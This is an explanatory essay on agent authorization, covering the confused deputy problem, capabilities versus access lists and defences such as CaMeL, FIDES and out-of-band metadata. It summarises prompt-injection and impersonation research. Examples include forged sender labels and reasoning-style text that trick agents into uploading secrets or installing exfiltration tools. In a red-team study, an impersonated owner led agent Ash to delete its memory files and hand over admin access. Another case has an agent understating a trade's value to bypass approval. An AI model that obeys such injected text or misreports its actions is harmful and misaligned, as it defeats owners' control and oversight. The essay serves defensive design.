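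The database agent could make the same mistake. Suppose it can save a report in a file that the sender names. Alice's agent, which is local and authenticated, asks it to save the March sales in a file called "access-list". Alice is allowed to read the March sales, so the request satisfies all six rules. The database agent maintains the access list, so the operating system lets it write to that file, and it replaces the list with sales figures.

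The security vector was correct throughout. The agent checked Alice's right to read the records, but used its own right to write the file. It could also have checked whether Alice was allowed to write to that file, but a programmer has to remember to add such a check wherever a sender can name a resource.

Identity does help with a simpler kind of confusion. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The agent can read the personnel database, but the employee isn't allowed to. If the agent checks the employee's rights instead of its own, it will refuse. This works only if the employee's identity reaches the program that makes the decision. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a user allows one agent to summarise invoices, and that agent asks a finance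 agent to make a payment without passing on that its permission was read-only. The payment service authenticates the finance agent correctly and can't detect the problem.

### The case for capabilities

Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each identify a resource and give the holder the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT. A user who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of its name. A user with no right to write to BILL would have no capability for it, and so couldn't pass one to the compiler.

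Unix-like systems can do much the same with open files. In the UT Austin lecture slides *The Confused Deputy*, a small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler. If the launcher has only the user's rights, it can't open BILL.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), explain the difference using ambient authority, meaning authority that a program uses without choosing it. They compare an access list to a door that opens automatically for anyone it recognises. The person walking through doesn't select a key, so nobody can tell which of several authorities they meant to use. With capabilities, a program must choose which one to use each time, and the choice of resource and the right to use it can't come from different people.

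Their other main argument is that capabilities can grant rights more narrowly. Access lists usually name people, because an administrator can't keep adding and removing programs that run for a few seconds. Every program Alice runs therefore tends to get all her rights. With capabilities, she can give a program access to only the two files it needs. The run identifiers in current systems could reduce this difference, but somebody still has to decide what each run may do.

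Miller and colleagues argue that the two approaches are not equivalent, even if each can record the same table of who may use what, because the table omits how rights change hands. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later proved in a formal model that the two are fundamentally different.

A program that uses capabilities can still be confused. Miller and colleagues warn that a program which tries all its capabilities until one works is no safer than it was without them.

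Broad capabilities don't help much either. Mellafe Zuvic examined three widely used toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payments. All three let a developer choose an agent's tools, but by default none checked whether each use of a tool was allowed. In a test with a simulated payment system, LangChain carried out an instruction to send a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. ScopeGate refused the same instruction because the account wasn't on a list the operator wrote. A capability in Hardy's sense would also have blocked the instruction, because it would have been for one particular account.

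### Stolen tokens, revocation and accountability

A thief can use a stolen capability just like a stolen bearer token. This is less of a problem inside an operating system designed for capabilities, because the system stores them where programs can't copy them as ordinary data. Across a network, a capability is usually a string of bits. Gray and colleagues were particularly concerned that a mobile agent would carry its capabilities through malicious machines. Tying a capability to a cryptographic key prevents simple theft, but the recipient then has to authenticate the holder of that key, so the decision depends on identity again.

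Capabilities can be made revocable, though easier withdrawal of rights seems to be another advantage of access lists. An administrator can delete Alice's name from a list but can't take a capability back from her agent. Miller and colleagues answer this with a method from 1974. Suppose Alice wants to give Bob access to a database for a week. She gives him a capability for a small forwarding program, which passes his messages to the database, and she keeps the power to switch the program off. When she does, Bob's capability stops working, and so do any copies he has given to others.

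This works well if Alice sets it up beforehand and keeps track of which forwarder she gave to whom. But an access list makes it much easier for an administrator to see everyone who can read the contracts today. Forwarders also don't work well with tokens that a recipient checks without contacting anyone. Those tokens generally have to expire, as remembered decisions do.

Accountability is probably the strongest reason to keep identities. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a capability as "incontestable proof that the presenter is authorized", but that doesn't establish who the presenter is. If Alice gives three agents the same capability and one of them leaks a contract, a log of the capabilities used can't show which agent did it. She could instead give each agent a separate forwarder that keeps its own log. The logs would then show which forwarder was used for the leak, but not whether the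 agent she gave it to had passed it on.

Neither approach stops an agent from leaking data by combining actions that are each permitted. For example, an agent that may read contracts and email customers can email one customer's contract to another. Preventing this requires inspecting the email. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proposes capabilities limited to a particular purpose, and proves that no system of this sort can prevent every leak if it ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends.

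### The compromise in D'Agents

D'Agents relied mainly on access lists, but Gray and colleagues suggested a way to add capabilities. A database agent would check the security vector on another agent's first request as usual. It could then return a capability for later requests, but only if the requesting agent was on the same machine. The capability would be the kind of token described earlier, containing the requesting agent's local number and arrival time, so it would expire as soon as that agent left the machine.

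Suppose Alice's agent arrives at 10:02:11 and gets the local number 17. It asks for the March sales, and the database agent returns a capability that contains "agent 17, arrived 10:02:11, may read the March sales". The capability then behaves as follows:

| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| Agent 17 presents the capability at 10:15 | Accepted, without another look at the access list |
| Agent 23, on the same machine, presents a copy | Refused, because the number and arrival time don't match |
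| Agent 17 moves away, and a malicious machine copies the capability | The copy is useless, because its holder has left |
| Alice's agent returns at 11:40 as agent 31 | Refused; it has to request a new capability |

The database agent needs the sender's number and arrival time to make this comparison. D'Agents already returns the sender's identifier with each message, but the six facts in the vector don't include the arrival time, so the server would have to supply it.

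This largely solves the problem of theft and leaves no valid capabilities on other machines for an administrator to track down. It only partly solves revocation, because an agent keeps its capability for as long as it stays. An expiry time would fix that. Accountability is as good as with an access list, since each capability belongs to one agent with a recorded owner.

But the compromise doesn't solve Hardy's problem. His compiler was safe only because a user could pass it a capability for the debugging file, and a D'Agents capability doesn't work for anyone except its original holder. Alice's agent couldn't pass the database agent a working capability for the file where it wants the March sales written. It would have to send the file's name, and the database agent could again overwrite its own access list.

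A modern system could allow transfers that the holder makes deliberately. Alice's agent could sign a permission that lets the database agent write to one file until 10:30. A thief couldn't use the permission, because it names the database agent. The storage service would check that Alice may write to that file, and refuse if the file were the access list. For this to work, the database agent must present Alice's permission when it saves her report, and the storage service must not use the database agent's own rights instead.

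## When the recipient is a language model

The D'Agents search engine ran fixed code that compared certain items in the security vector with required values, and nothing in the text of a query could make it skip the comparison. A language model reads its input as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text), with no separate variable for the vector, and bases its reply on the whole sequence. To tell the model that a message came from Alice's agent, the developer's software has to put that fact in the same sequence as the message.

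A sender can write text that looks like a security vector, and the language model will read it along with the rest of its input. The model may also read the genuine vector but not act on it, because no code forces it to refuse when the owner's status is "claimed but unchecked".

Software can give the model facts about a sender as ordinary text or through the special markers that separate one speaker's text from another's. It can also keep the facts outside the model, where ordinary code uses them to allow or block actions.

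### Facts in ordinary text

The simplest method is to put a line such as "Sender: outside the firm, unverified" above the message. Han (2026), in *The Envelope Layer*, tested how much such labels help. An attacking agent used A2A to ask another agent to install a tool, which would then send a decoy file back to the attacker. The targets were three agent programs, OpenClaw, Claude Code and Hermes, each running five models from Chinese companies. (Claude Code normally runs Anthropic's own models.)

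Han's weak label showed only that the message had arrived over A2A. The strong label also named the sender and marked it as untrusted, and a statement in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) reinforced the label. In some runs, the attacker added a forged line claiming the message came directly from the user. The table gives the share of 100 attempts in which the model complied with at least part of the request.

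| Program | No label | Weak label | Strong label | Strong label and forged line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 84% | 69% | 28% | 23% |
| Claude Code | 74% | 42% | 13% | 52% |

The strong label helped a lot in both programs. In Claude Code it also cut the share of attempts in which the attacker actually got the file from 68% to 2%, but one forged line undid more than half of the label's benefit. In OpenClaw the forgery had no clear effect, and in Hermes it raised the figure from 34% to 52%. The programs differ in several ways, including where they place the label, so it is hard to know which difference mattered.

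The choice of model mattered at least as much. With the strong label and no forgery, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max refused all 60 attempts, while Kimi K2.7 Code complied in 62% of them. The forged line raised Kimi's compliance rate to 95%.

The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Han measured the unlabelled attacks on a different day from the labelled ones, and OpenClaw refused only 16% of them, compared with 39% in an earlier study that used the same attack. In a smaller test that mixed labelled and unlabelled runs on one day, having no label was again worst.

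Models also react strongly when a warning is removed. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, studied models that approve or refuse actions proposed by other agents. Each of the 40 risky actions tested, such as giving a contractor access to a company dashboard, came with a claim that somebody had authorized it. In one version, a note marked the claim as unverified and attributed it to a planning agent. Hu removed that note in the other version.

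| Model | Approved with the note | Approved without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% |

The note had no effect on Mistral-7B and the largest effect on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a recent model. Most of the 11 models tested are small and a couple of years old, so the average matters less than the range.

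Qwen2.5-14B approved 16% of the risky actions when Hu described the claim as "unverified" and 87% when Hu described it as "requester-reported". A security vector for a model should therefore state outright whether a claim has been verified, rather than leave the model to infer this from the claim's source.

Hu tried to fix this by telling models not to accept unverified authorization. The instruction removed the effect in two models and made it worse in a third, while Llama-3.1-8B began to refuse many legitimate requests.

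The software could also delete imitation labels from incoming messages, as a mail gateway deletes forged headers. Imitation labels are harder to find, because a header has a fixed name that a program can search for, while a sender can claim the director's approval in any number of ways. A label in ordinary text helps, but it can't be the only safeguard against an unauthorized payment.

### Facts in role markers

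Developers train chat models on conversations in which special tokens mark the start and end of each speaker's text. Well-designed software inserts these tokens itself and treats any imitation of them in a message as ordinary text. If Mallory types the characters of the marker that opens a user's turn, the model therefore receives those characters as ordinary text instead of the real marker.

The markers improve on a typed label, but they carry little information. OpenAI's first Model Spec (2024), which sets out how its models should behave, lists five roles for a message: platform, developer, user, assistant and tool. None of them means "another agent", let alone "the managing director's agent, verified at 09:14".

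More seriously, models don't reliably use the markers to work out who is speaking. To find the cause, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, put identical passages of web text inside different role markers and trained a simple classifier to recognise the role from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers.

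They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening that included the model's own reasoning. With the correct markers, the classifier gave the reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being the model's reasoning. The average was 83% when the researchers removed all the markers, and 85% when they marked the whole conversation as the user's text. The style of the passages had the same internal effect as the marker, and outweighed it when the two conflicted.

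This confusion affects what agents do. In one test, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden instruction to upload a file of secrets. The instruction alone succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on every model except one, where the rate was 26%. When the page also contained text in the style of the model's own reasoning, the success rate rose to 56–70%. In a related test with harmful chat requests, rewriting the false reasoning in a different style while keeping the same argument cut its success rate from 61% to 10%.

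Ye and colleagues also ran 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, and grouped them by how strongly the model confused the roles. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the least confusion and 70% in the group with the most. They tested models from 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family, and newer models may do better. But unlike the separate variables in D'Agents, role markers depend on the model's training to respect them.

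### What developers say about other agents' messages

Model developers publish rules, based on these roles, about whose instructions a model should follow. The October version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) tells the model to obey users and developers except in certain cases, when it should refuse or give a safer answer. When instructions conflict, those from a higher authority take precedence.

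Quoted text, attachments and tool outputs have a lower status than messages sent directly to the model. The 2024 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes, told models to assume that such text contains untrusted data and to treat any instructions in it as information, not as orders.

The authority of another agent's message therefore depends on how the developer's software delivers it. The message has no authority of its own if it arrives as a tool output, but it has the user's authority if it arrives as a user message. A2A sets the role field to "user" on everything a client sends, so if a developer copies that role straight into the model's input, the model treats any agent that can reach the server as the user.

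Anthropic's rules are similar. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith list three kinds of "principals" for Anthropic's Claude models: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the users of those products. Principals are defined by their role, so an agent can be an operator or a user, just as a human can. Claude should treat instructions from an agent that is not a principal as information, like instructions in a document or a search result.

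Suppose the invoice agent gets a message from a supplier's agent asking for payment to a new account. Under either company's rules, the model should treat the message as information that the supplier's agent wants the account changed, then follow the firm's instructions for such cases. Neither set of rules establishes whose agent sent the message. Both describe how the developer intends its model to behave, and Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution.

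### Facts outside the model's reach

If the facts and the decision are both outside the model, a persuasive message can't change either. Redpanda, a company that sells data-streaming software, has built a product on this principle. Akidau, Rockwood and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents*, describe "out-of-band metadata channels", which carry identities, policies and records through the surrounding infrastructure. These channels have three defining properties:

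- The agent can neither read them nor write to them.
- Fixed configuration determines what they do. For example, a counter enforces a limit of 10 trades an hour, so the limit doesn't depend on the model remembering an instruction.
- They work across different systems, so a user's identity can follow a request from a login service through several agents to a database.

Redpanda's demonstration manages investments for several clients. It works as follows:

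1. A Signal Agent looks for market news that matters to a client and publishes what it finds.
2. A Decision Agent reads the news, checks the client's holdings, and recommends a trade with an estimated value.
3. The infrastructure compares the value with a threshold. It sends smaller trades straight on and holds larger ones for a person to approve.
4. An Execution Agent places the approved orders with a broker.

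When the Decision Agent requests a client's holdings, a gateway identifies the client from the agent's credentials and adds the client's identity to the request. The model can't specify a client itself, so it couldn't request another client's account even if a malicious news article prompted it to. Each agent can also use only certain message channels, so the Signal Agent can't place an order.

A misled agent can bypass the approval threshold by understating a trade's value. Suppose a firm sets the threshold at $10,000, and the Decision Agent recommends 500 shares at $100 each but reports the estimated value as $5,000. The $50,000 trade would go through without approval. Akidau and colleagues maintain that misreporting can't bypass the check, because the check happens after the agent has finished. But the check still gives the wrong answer if it uses the agent's incorrect number. The infrastructure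 should calculate the value itself by multiplying the number of shares by the current price.

Akidau and colleagues, who all work for Redpanda, describe a design but report no measurements, such as how many attacks the product stopped or how many legitimate tasks it blocked. They also assume that the infrastructure is sound and that administrators have written the right policies. Their main argument doesn't depend on a benchmark, though, because nothing in the model's input can change the client's identity if a gateway adds it after the model has finished writing its request.

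For the sales database, this means using the sender's rights to decide which records the model gets. If Bob's agent may see only the price list, the software should fetch nothing else, because once a confidential contract is in the model's input, its secrecy depends on the model not revealing it.

### What the model still needs to know

The model often needs the sender's identity to interpret a request, even though it would be simplest to hide the identity entirely and let code make every decision. "Send me the latest figures" means different things coming from the sales director and from the head of personnel, and "use my usual account" is impossible to follow without knowing whose account it is.

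The model also needs the sender's status to refuse sensibly. When Redpanda's gateway blocks a request, the agent gets a standard error, and the developer decides what happens next. A model told only that a payment failed may keep trying, or tell the sender that the bank is having problems. If it is also told the sender's status, it can request a signed message from an unchecked sender and withhold useful details from a possible impostor.

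Some evidence suggests that models use verified facts well. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested 15 models that approve or refuse an agent's actions. When the models had only the agent's own description of an action, they caught 30% of attacks. When they had a card of trusted fields showing what the action would really do, they caught 98%. Part of that improvement came from the test's design. With the card, the models did worst, at 88%, when the attacker had replaced a value with another plausible one.

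In the same study, the agent's description did little harm once the card was there. Removing the description changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any model. So a developer can probably show a model the sender's own description along with the verified facts, as long as the facts come from a trusted program.

#### An impostor in a new channel

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes what can happen when an agent has to work out for itself who sent a message. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to find weaknesses in agents that had email, file storage and accounts on Discord, a chat service. One agent, Ash, had an owner called Chris.

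A researcher changed their display name to "Chris", the owner's name, and gave Ash orders. In the channel where the two had already been talking, Ash noticed that the researcher's user ID, which Discord doesn't let people change, was not the owner's, and it refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same name. Ash had no record there of the earlier conversation and accepted the name without checking the ID. On the researcher's orders, it deleted the files that held its memory and configuration and let the researcher reassign administrative access.

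This incident shows that a model can make the right check in one conversation and leave it out of the next, though a single incident doesn't show how often such tricks work. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's user ID in the agent's standing instructions. It would be safer to have ordinary code compare the sender's ID with the owner's for every message and refuse to delete the files for anyone else.

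#### When a model believes a claim

A model's belief about who is speaking can be harmless in itself. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), the models Qwen and Mistral accepted a person's claim to be their developer but gave that person no extra rights. The belief becomes dangerous if other software saves it. For example, if a summary of the conversation contains "role: developer, status: verified", a program that reads it later may treat this as an established fact, although only the model judged the claim.

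The study recommends storing an identity with its issuer, the strength of the evidence for it and an expiry time. Text from a model must never be able to create or upgrade the issuer or the strength of the evidence.

#### When a true label misleads

Genuine identities can also cause harm. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied orchestrators, agents that divide a job among several subagents. In each of the study's 1,890 tasks, one of four subagents had a risky goal, and most tasks displayed some information about which model each subagent was running. The researchers could change these labels without changing the models.

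The orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks when the labels correctly stated which subagents belonged to its own model family, and in 74.6% when the family labels were reversed. The mix of subagents sometimes changed with the label, so the label may not account for the whole difference. When another subagent had contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still acted on it in 72% of cases, averaged over 16 combinations of model and software.

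Mao and colleagues then tried hiding the labels and, separately, proving that they were genuine. The table shows their score for harm at the end of a task, with higher scores meaning more harm.

| Software | Ordinary labels | Labels hidden | Labels proved genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 |

Proving the labels raised the harm score in all three cases, though only negligibly in OpenClaw. Hiding them improved most of the other measures, such as whether the orchestrator detected a risk, but lowered the harm score only in OpenClaw. All these runs used the same orchestrator model, MiniMax-M3.

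The labels accurately identified which model a subagent was running, but the orchestrator needed to know whether the subagent's advice was safe. Authentication made an irrelevant fact more convincing, which is another reason to leave the program and model version out of most security vectors. A developer who shows a model the sender's status should also state what that status doesn't prove, for example "verified as Bob's agent; nobody has checked the contents".

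### Labels that follow the text

When people and agents forward messages, they send text they didn't write. If Bob's agent forwards a stranger's email to the invoice agent, the vector correctly lists Bob as the verified owner, but the stranger wrote most of the text. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks*, point out that an authenticated message can still contain malicious instructions. They propose labeling the text itself with its source, keeping the label on the text in the agent's memory and on anything derived from it, and checking the label before any protected action. They simulated other parts of their design but not this one.

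Labels in ordinary text tend to get lost when programs rewrite that text. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, programs that summarised an agent's notes dropped the "unverified" label from claims in 10–13% of cases. Programs that compressed notes for long-term memory dropped it in 36–90%, depending on the model. After the claims had passed through both kinds of program, three models acting as approvers accepted 57–81% of the risky actions, compared with 0–5% when the label was intact.

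A better summariser kept the warning's wording 98% of the time, but two models acting as approvers still accepted 43–48% of the risky actions. The summary often said that the action was authorized and added at the end that verification was not available, so the warning was no longer clearly attached to the claim.

An agent's memory can also outweigh a label. In part of his study, which used a single model, Han gave agents a memory of an earlier request of the same type. The model went along with 40% of attacks when it had no memory, 81% when it had a memory of such a task succeeding, and 6% when it had a memory of one failing.

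Stored text can also change after the agent has accepted it. Another researcher in *Agents of Chaos* persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its chat server and save a link to it in memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, later added a list of banned members. When asked to enforce the bans, Ash removed people from the server.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proposes a defence against this sort of trick. The owner signs a separate document containing the agent's rules, and a program accepts a new version only if the owner has signed it too, so a sentence in a diary or a shared file can't change the rules, however official it sounds.

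#### How code can keep track of sources

In two designs from 2025, ordinary code carries the labels, so the labels don't depend on a model copying them. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Debenedetti and colleagues, describes one of these designs, CaMeL, which uses two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other extracts details from untrusted text but can't use any tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where every value came from, and checks a policy before each tool call. A stranger's email can therefore supply a value for the program but can't add a step to it.

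*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues) describes FIDES, a system that labels each piece of data with how far to trust it and who may see it. Anything the agent produces from several pieces gets the most restrictive of their labels. If the main model reads a stranger's email directly, everything it writes afterwards counts as untrusted, because the email might have influenced it. FIDES can avoid this by storing the email in a variable, which the model can pass to a tool without reading it.

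#### A blocked payment

Suppose Bob's agent sends the invoice agent this request: "Please pay the March invoice from Northfield Paper. Their email is attached." The email says that Northfield has changed banks and gives a new account number. It actually comes from a fraudster. A system that follows the text's labels would handle the request like this:

1. The firm's message server verifies Bob's agent. It labels the request "Bob, verified" and the attached email "outside sender, claimed but unchecked".
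2. A model that sees only Bob's request writes a plan: find the amount in the accounts system, find the account number in the email, and make the payment.
3. The software gets the amount, £1,840, and labels it "accounts system, verified".
4. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the account number. The software copies the email's label to the number.
5. Before making the payment, the software checks the label on each value.

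| Value | Source | Status | Does the policy allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier: Northfield Paper | Bob's request | Verified | Yes, because Bob may request payments |
| Amount: £1,840 | Accounts system | Verified | Yes |
| Account: ending in 5513 | Attached email | Claimed but unchecked | No, because account numbers must come from the firm's supplier register |

The software blocks the payment and tells the model why. The model can then ask somebody to call Northfield on the number the firm already has. If the change turns out to be genuine, that person updates the supplier register, and the payment can go through with the account number listed there.

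If the whole message had had a single vector, the code would have found a verified sender who may request payments, and it could have paid the fraudster. The email's label also has to reach the payment tool along with the account number, because the tool otherwise gets only the number.

The system would still have failed if Bob's agent had pasted the email into its own message, because the server would have labelled all of it "Bob, verified". Bob's software therefore has to label the email when it arrives and keep that label when it forwards the text. The firm can require this only within its own trust domain.

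#### The cost in completed tasks

These restrictions also block some legitimate work. Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of realistic office, travel and banking tasks for agents. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, about one-twelfth fewer than the 84% completed by the same kind of agent without the defence.

A strict system will interfere with some jobs much more than others. An agent that pays known suppliers rarely needs to take an account number from an email. But if the director says "read this customer's email and do what they ask", the model can't write the plan until it has read the untrusted text. The system then has to refuse, limit the customer to a list of harmless actions, or require a person's approval. If it requires approval too often, people may start approving requests without reading them.

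Tracking sources also doesn't help with false statements that never reach a protected action. A stranger's email can still lead the model to write a misleading summary, and someone who trusts it may make the payment themselves. The software should therefore display the label next to the summary.
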